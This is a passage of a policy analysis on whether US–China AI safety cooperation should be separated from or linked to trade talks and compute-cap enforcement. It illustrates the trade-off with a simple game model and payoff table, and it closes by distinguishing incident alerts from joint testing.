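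The first round of AI talks took place within the trade consultations, and Bessent handles both. That gives AI a place in the most active set of meetings between the two governments. But if China suspended the trade consultations over a new chip rule, the AI talks might stop too unless they had their own staff and schedule.

Critics of separation can reply that it gives up leverage. A government that promises to continue safety cooperation whatever happens cannot deter cheating on a compute cap by threatening to end that cooperation. The cap game gives a rough idea of how much that leverage is worth. Suppose that safety cooperation brings each country 1 point a round on top of its payoffs from the cap, and that either country would respond to cheating by ending cooperation permanently.

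| | Cap and safety talks separate | Cap and safety talks linked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest w that deters cheating found after one round | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Longest delay before discovery that still deters, with w at 0.9 | 6 rounds | 8 rounds |
| Cost to each country of a round of mistaken retaliation | 2 points | 3 points |

Linking makes cheating less attractive. The cheater still gains 2 points in each round before discovery, but then loses 3 points a round instead of 2. This helps most when a secret project would take a long time to find. If discovery is quick and w is 0.9, the cap already deters cheating, and linking only increases the losses from mistakes.

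Threatening to end safety cooperation also gives a country less leverage than the table suggests, because it would lose its own point by following through. A threat to withhold chips is easier to believe, since the government that carries it out loses some sales but may slow a rival that has just cheated.

A government could also offer chips in exchange for safety cooperation. For instance, the United States might offer licences if China agreed to report incidents within a day. That could produce a working channel sooner than general statements have. But China would have a reason to demand something in return for each further safety measure, including ones it wanted anyway, and to stop reporting if the United States withdrew the licences.

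The answer may therefore differ between kinds of safety cooperation. Incident alerts are most valuable during a crisis, when the two governments are most likely to be quarrelling, so alerts should continue through any dispute. Joint testing can pause for a few months with less danger, and a government could reasonably suspend it if the partner misused what it learned. The two governments could write this distinction into the channel's rules, so each would know in advance which kinds of cooperation the other might withdraw.
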